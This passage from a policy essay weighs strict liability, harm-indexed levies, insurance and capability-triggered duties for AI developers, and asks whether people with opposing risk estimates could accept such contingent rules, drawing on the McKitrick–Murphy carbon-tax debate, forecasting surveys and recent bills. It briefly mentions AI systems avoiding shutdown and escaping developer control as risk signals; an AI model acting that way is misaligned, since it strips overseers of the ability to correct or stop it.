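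A safety law can weaken liability even if legislators didn't intend it to, because judges sometimes conclude that a set of regulations has displaced tort law. Weil told AXRP that legislators can prevent this with a savings clause, which states that the law does not affect existing claims.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, accepts some limits on liability in exchange for certainty. Developers alone would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that caused, or easily could have caused, a catastrophe. With a single liable party, insurers can concentrate their money on one policy. But a business that used a model recklessly would owe nothing for such an event, and nobody would owe anything for harm above the limit.

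Negligence law works poorly with Trout's single specialised insurer. Courts judge a developer's care by the practices of its industry, so an insurer that covered the whole industry could keep claims down by keeping standards low. Trout warns that the insurer might even oppose safety research that would raise those standards. Strict liability removes this incentive because the insurer pays for harm whatever the standard is.

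Governments could also charge for the same harm twice. In World B, a developer subject to both strict liability and a levy on last year's harm would pay $18 billion for $10 billion of harm, unless the state subtracted damages from the levy. Weil avoids one overlap by setting a threshold at the most harm a developer can insure against, initially about $10 billion. Ordinary damages would apply up to the threshold, and punitive damages only to the risk above it. If a developer could buy $100 billion of cover, the threshold would rise to that amount. A government insurance fee for uninsurable disasters would charge for the same risk as punitive damages, so a court would need to subtract the fees from any punitive award.

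A capability duty and strict liability do not overlap in this way. The developer pays for the safeguards and for any harm they fail to prevent, and both are real costs of releasing the model.

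## Finding terms that people with different risk estimates accept

Any of these packages would need votes from people who disagree about the danger. McKitrick writes that if a tax follows the temperature, everybody will "expect to get the policy they think best". Sceptics expect the tax to stay low and worried people expect it to climb, so both can vote for the same formula.

The three-worlds example shows how this could work for AI. Under strict liability, the sceptic expects the developer to pay about $0.7 billion over five years, and the worried person expects it to pay about $23 billion. Suppose the sceptic wants developers to pay less and the worried person wants them to pay more. Both would prefer strict liability to any fixed charge between those figures. Compared with a fixed charge of $5 billion, the sceptic would expect liability to save the developer about $4.3 billion, while the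 worried person would expect it to cost the developer about $18 billion more.

The table applies each person's probabilities to some of the instruments, with amounts in billions of dollars. It leaves out the cost of tying up the deposit.

| | Sceptic expects the developer to pay | Worried person expects it to pay | Worried person expects it to pay before year four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 0.7 | 23 | 1.8 |
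| Capability duty | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Insurance that rises with capability | 4.8 | 27 | 4.1 |
| $1.1 billion levy with a $20 billion deposit | 1.6 | 7.8 | 0.65, with 20 more on deposit |

The sceptic expects $1.1 billion of harm and the worried person expects $103 billion. Strict liability suits the sceptic well, but even the worried person expects less than a tenth of the $23 billion to be paid before year four. Insurance brings more of the money forward, but by the sceptic's estimate it costs over four times the harm. The capability duty costs the same however dangerous AI proves to be, so they can't use it to bet on their different estimates. They might still agree to it because it is cheap, but the sceptic would be making a concession.

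### Betting on a disputed fact

Negotiators call this kind of deal a contingent contract, because its terms depend on how an uncertain event turns out. *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen*, from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, gives the example of a builder who promises to finish a room in two months and a homeowner who doubts it. The homeowner offers a 5% bonus if the builder finishes on time, with a 5% deduction if the builder finishes late.

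Suppose a homeowner agrees to pay a builder $100,000 for a job, plus $5,000 if it finishes on time or minus $5,000 if it is late. The builder thinks he has a 90% chance of finishing on time, and the homeowner thinks he has a 40% chance. The builder expects to gain 0.9 × $5,000 − 0.1 × $5,000 = $4,000. The homeowner expects to save 0.6 × $5,000 − 0.4 × $5,000 = $1,000. Both like the deal, even though they still disagree about the schedule. A builder who had lied about the schedule would probably refuse it, so the offer also tests his honesty.

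The article cites a warning from the Harvard professor Guhan Subramanian that the other party may know more than you do. For example, a misinformed homeowner could pay a bonus for work that would have finished on time anyway. AI developers know far more than the public about how their models misbehave. If they readily accept a formula, people worried about AI should ask whether the developers already know it will keep costing them little.

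The comparison with a building contract is also imperfect because the builder and the homeowner bet their own money, whereas a sceptical commentator and a worried campaigner would be betting the AI developer's. The commentator and the campaigner lose nothing by exaggerating, so their support for a formula reveals less about what they believe.

The builder and the homeowner also both want a new room, but a sceptic may be happy with no law at all. A sceptic who cares only about developers' costs would accept strict liability to avoid something worse. Without a deal, a 10% chance that Congress would impose the $52 billion midpoint charge from the earlier example would mean an expected cost of $5.2 billion, and liability would be cheaper. A 1% chance would mean an expected cost of $0.52 billion, and the sceptic would do better to hold out. Agreement therefore depends on who is likely to win without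 a deal, as well as on what each side believes about AI. A sceptic who thinks that companies should pay for the harm they do would accept liability without that threat.

### How far apart the two sides are

In the example, the catastrophe in World C has a probability of 0.1% or 20%, and real people have disagreed by about that much. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. All the worried participants were specialists in relevant fields.

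Participants sceptical of AI risk and participants worried about it read and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Many of the participants who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

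Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. Both groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could operate on their own and avoid being shut down. The institute, which published the results in 2024, calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Much of the remaining disagreement came from broader views of the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones.

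The two sides can accept a contingent rule without changing their minds, but only if they expect different signals, and they may not, at least for a while. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint essay by people from opposing camps. Three of them helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Two others, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. Members of both camps had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

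The argument that people with high and low risk estimates could both accept such a rule has a serious problem if they expect similar events over the next few years. Both groups would then expect the rule to cost about the same during that time. The more worried group expects the higher costs to come later, when it thinks they may no longer help.

Some views have moved closer since 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040, first in mid-2025 and again nine months later. The scale runs up to 10, and a technology as important as electricity scores 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved.

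However, a technology can have a huge impact without being dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about harm directly in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert saw a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70%, and the public put it at 35%. If such an event does happen, experts and superforecasters both saw a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031.

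Most of the sceptics in 2023 were superforecasters, so their 70% is striking. But an event that kills 50 people is very different from extinction, and the survey's highlights give forecasts of a global catastrophe only for the experts. The highlights therefore don't show whether the older gap has closed.

The forecasts give some support to rules that charge for harm, because both groups think the charges will probably be large. But the forecasts don't show that large charges would come before a catastrophe, if one is coming.

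### McKitrick and Murphy

Around the start of 2010, Murphy questioned the argument that people with different risk estimates could agree on such a policy. He did so on MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, where McKitrick replied. Murphy admired the idea of calling both sides' bluff but thought they would start arguing again over the details.

Murphy argued that the tax has to start low for sceptics to accept it, then rise steeply at the first sign of warming for worried people to accept it. But temperatures go up and down naturally, so a steep formula could trigger a damaging tax during a natural warm spell even if the sceptics were right. With a gentler formula, natural cooling could hide a dangerous trend for five years while the tax stayed far too low. The economist Alex Tabarrok had suggested a tax that rose faster as the evidence got stronger, so that it need not lag. Murphy replied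 that a false alarm would do more damage under a steeper formula.

An AI levy would have the same problem. Suppose it starts at $20 million a year, the yearly harm in World A, and one large fraud doubles the measured harm for a year. A levy proportional to harm would rise to $40 million, which the worried person would think trivial. If the formula instead multiplied the levy by 20 whenever harm doubled, that one fraud would raise the developer's bill to $400 million, ten times the harm.

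McKitrick complained that Murphy was comparing the tax with an ideal policy that nobody could have, when every policy has to start from a guess. He added that a moving average would keep the tax steady. If people knew that the forecasts of rapid warming were right, they would expect a higher tax and plan for it, and if they didn't know, no policy could use that knowledge.

Murphy replied that he could easily name a better policy, which was to tax carbon at the best estimate of its damage and revise the estimate as evidence came in. Governments don't do this because people can't agree on the estimate, and Murphy thought the same dispute would prevent agreement on McKitrick's formula. He imagined how Joe Romm, a prominent climate campaigner, would react to the prospect of two cool years with hardly any tax. Romm would insist that the tax increase about twentyfold at the first slight rise in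 temperature, and no sceptic would accept that.

Murphy then offered his mirror-image tax, which would start at $100 a ton and fall if warming lagged. McKitrick had hoped to expose people who didn't trust their own predictions of warming, while Murphy's tax would expose sceptics who opposed government action whatever the temperature did. McKitrick did not respond to this proposal in the thread.

McKitrick's reply is a good defence of the tax as a policy for an uncertain world, but Murphy made the stronger argument about agreement. A rule can be better than its rivals and still fail to attract both sides. The mirror-image tax also shows that the starting rate decides who suffers while the evidence comes in. The public suffers if the rate starts low and the sceptics are wrong, and companies suffer if it starts high and the sceptics are right.

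The two sides would still disagree about the levy's slope even if both were perfectly reasonable. Suppose a near miss has a 50% chance of happening in World C and a 5% chance in each of the other two. If one happens, the sceptic's probability for World C should rise from 0.1% to about 1%, and the worried person's from 20% to about 71%. The expected harm from the catastrophe then rises by about $4.5 billion for the sceptic and about $257 billion for the worried person. No single increase in the levy would look right to both, even though they agree about the evidence.

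### Trusting the signal and the politicians

Some sceptics of AI regulation doubt that its cost would depend on the harm AI does. Dean Ball, who proposed shielding certified developers from lawsuits, would limit or eliminate most tort liability for companies that build general-purpose models. In a discussion on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he predicts that lawyers would quickly stretch a law about catastrophes to cover many ordinary events. He doesn't want judges and juries deciding highly technical questions, and he thinks research casts serious doubt on whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies more careful.

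If he is right, the sceptic's $0.7 billion is too low. Suppose the sceptic expects courts to make the developer pay another $2 billion over five years for harm that its models did not cause. The expected bill is then $2.7 billion for $1.1 billion of harm, so the sceptic would prefer a fixed charge of $2 billion.

One commenter replied that most of Ball's arguments concerned companies and their customers, who can agree by contract on who pays for what. A stranger injured by a careless developer has no such contract. Somebody has to bear the loss, and leaving it with the victim is also a policy choice. High legal costs also keep victims from suing, the commenter added, which is a reason to make courts cheaper. This reply is strong on principle, but it would not change the costs Ball expects.

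People who worry more about AI have their own reason to distrust the signal, since it may barely move before a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the cybercrime losses Americans will report to the FBI. For 2031, the median forecast was $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The same panel put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. A tax proportional to these losses would therefore be only about 50% higher under rapid progress, even though the panel thought such a catastrophe five times as likely.

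Both sides also have to believe that politicians will leave the formula alone. Murphy expected Congress to break its promise to cut the carbon tax when temperatures fell. Once the tax was raising $100 billion a year, he wrote, senators would find reasons not to cut it, such as protecting the solar industry. McKitrick called this irrelevant, because other policies are no easier to relax. That may be true, but a sceptic who votes for the tax because it can fall still needs to believe that Congress would cut it if temperatures fell.

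People worried about AI have the opposite fear, that industry will get the rule repealed just as it starts to cost something. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* points out that President Trump's administration rescinded the Biden order on AI in its first week. The essay recommends laws that still work when the executive branch is hostile to them. For example, a proposed federal law would let AI whistleblowers go to court if the Labor Department had not ruled on their complaint within 180 days. Liability already works this way, since victims can sue without waiting for an agency. An index, though, depends on an auditor whom a new government could replace or underfund.

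McKitrick thought an indexed tax would make lobbying less useful. His example was Jeremy Grantham, an investor who was moving money out of coal while financing an institute that tries to shape climate policy. If the tax depended only on the temperature, investors like Grantham could profit only by forecasting the temperature correctly. The argument is weaker for AI, because developers can influence which incidents become known. In both cases, a company could still lobby to change the formula.

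Finally, the bargain works only with people who object to the cost of regulation. Murphy used the energy writer Rob Bradley as his example of someone who would want a low starting rate, but Bradley replied that a penny a ton was too high, and that $100 was too low to make any real difference to the climate. He did not want to give the government a new source of revenue, whatever the rate, and recalled that the federal income tax had once started at 1%. Another commenter suggested returning all the money to the public, which would answer the complaint about revenue but would not satisfy someone who didn't want the government to price carbon at all.

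### Two claims to be the compromise

Karnofsky and Weil each argue that people can accept their preferred instrument without agreeing about AI risk. Karnofsky argues in his Carnegie Endowment paper that if-then commitments could appeal both to people who expect dangerous capabilities very soon and to people who expect them late or never. He hoped that far more people would support a pause under specified conditions than an immediate one, and that this wider support would lead to regulation.

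Suppose one person thinks there is a 10% chance that a model will reach the weapons threshold, another thinks there is a 90% chance, and the duty would cost $800 million. The first person's expected cost is $80 million and the second's is $720 million. Accepting the duty is a bet only on whether the capability will arrive. Once a model reaches the threshold, the bet is settled, and a person who accepted the duty expecting to pay nothing has a reason to want the terms changed. Anthropic's experience fits this pattern, though the company had expected such capabilities and changed its policy mainly because its competitors had made no equivalent promise.

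Karnofsky's compromise also offers little to people who accept that models are becoming very capable but doubt that much harm will follow. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, agreed in the joint essay that models might match human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but they thought such scores were a poor guide to AI's effects in the world. In their view, rules triggered by capability would therefore depend on the wrong measure.

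Liability suits people with different risk estimates because the developer pays only if harm occurs. Weil claims that they therefore don't need to agree in advance on how large the risk is. He replies to those who worry about innovation that if AI is as promising as its supporters believe, companies will still have very strong reasons to invest after paying for the harm they do. The best argument to put to a sceptic is that anyone confident that AI is safe should expect to pay little.

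A bet that pays out if AI proves dangerous is a much worse offer to someone who expects extinction, because they would not be alive to collect and do not want compensation anyway. The strongest argument for the worried side is that it needs a rule that takes effect on incomplete evidence, and should make large concessions to get one, such as accepting higher thresholds and lower charges for ordinary harm.

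Some sceptics might not need much persuading. In the 2023 study, several of them found their own low estimates alarming. One thought policy should be the same for a 1% chance of losing most of humanity as for a 25% chance. Whether that sceptic and a worried person can agree on terms may depend much less on their probabilities than on whether they trust the government to act.

### What happened to real proposals

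No legislature seems to have voted on an AI rule whose cost depends only on how dangerous AI proves to be, so the political record is only indirect evidence of whether people with different risk estimates would accept one. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, combined several approaches. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply.

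Much of that cost would have been the same whether AI proved safe or dangerous. Newsom also objected to the trigger, arguing that a model's size and training cost were poor guides to its danger and that smaller models could be just as harmful. But he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on transparency and reporting. Ball had opposed SB 1047's approach to liability, but in the Hyperdimensional discussion he describes one of his own proposals as not very different from it.

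Weil objected that the proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws would replace the states' emerging rules with nothing, since Congress has a poor record of regulating technology. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. Senators who agreed on little else about AI voted to preserve the states' powers without having to agree on how the states should use them.

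Anthropic's leaked bill is a closer test because its strongest power depended on evidence of danger. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

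In principle, this resembles Karnofsky's compromise. A sceptic would expect the government never to use the power, while a worried person would expect it to do so soon. But many worried people were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. He also feared that passing it would rule out stronger regulation later. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called its proposals sensible, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company agreed to revise the bill.

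The critics' objection to the word "imminent" seems right. In World C, a test might show in year two that a model could help someone make a weapon, but nobody could show that an attack was about to happen. The government would not have the power to act until it was nearly too late.

There is also a reasonable case for setting a high bar for government intervention. The Defense Department tried to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Asterisk. In June 2026 the government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, the Forecasting Research Institute notes. Anthropic therefore has good reason to want courts and precise thresholds to limit officials' power to block its products. Many sceptics of AI risk would want the same protection for all companies, including ones they dislike.

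McKitrick's demand that his tax replace other carbon rules helps explain why overriding other laws causes so much trouble. Replacing those rules makes the bargain worth accepting for a sceptic, but a worried person would be giving up protection today for a formula that might not respond in time. The two sides could compromise by suspending the other rules only while the signal stayed low, so that the rules returned automatically if it rose.

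So far, sceptics of AI risk have been more willing to support rules that produce information. Narayanan and Kapoor joined the *AI 2027* team in backing mandatory transparency about safety measures, regular independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. Sceptics can support these measures because they cost little if AI is safe and would help show whether it is. The Trump administration, which prefers existing liability law to new rules, has relied instead on voluntary commitments, including its September 2026 White House accord with AI companies.

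The accord does not make anyone's costs rise with the danger, and a company can abandon a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive. Compulsory audits would be harder to abandon. As long as people outside the companies can see the results, the audits could also provide some of the evidence needed to set a later tax, insurance premium or capability trigger.
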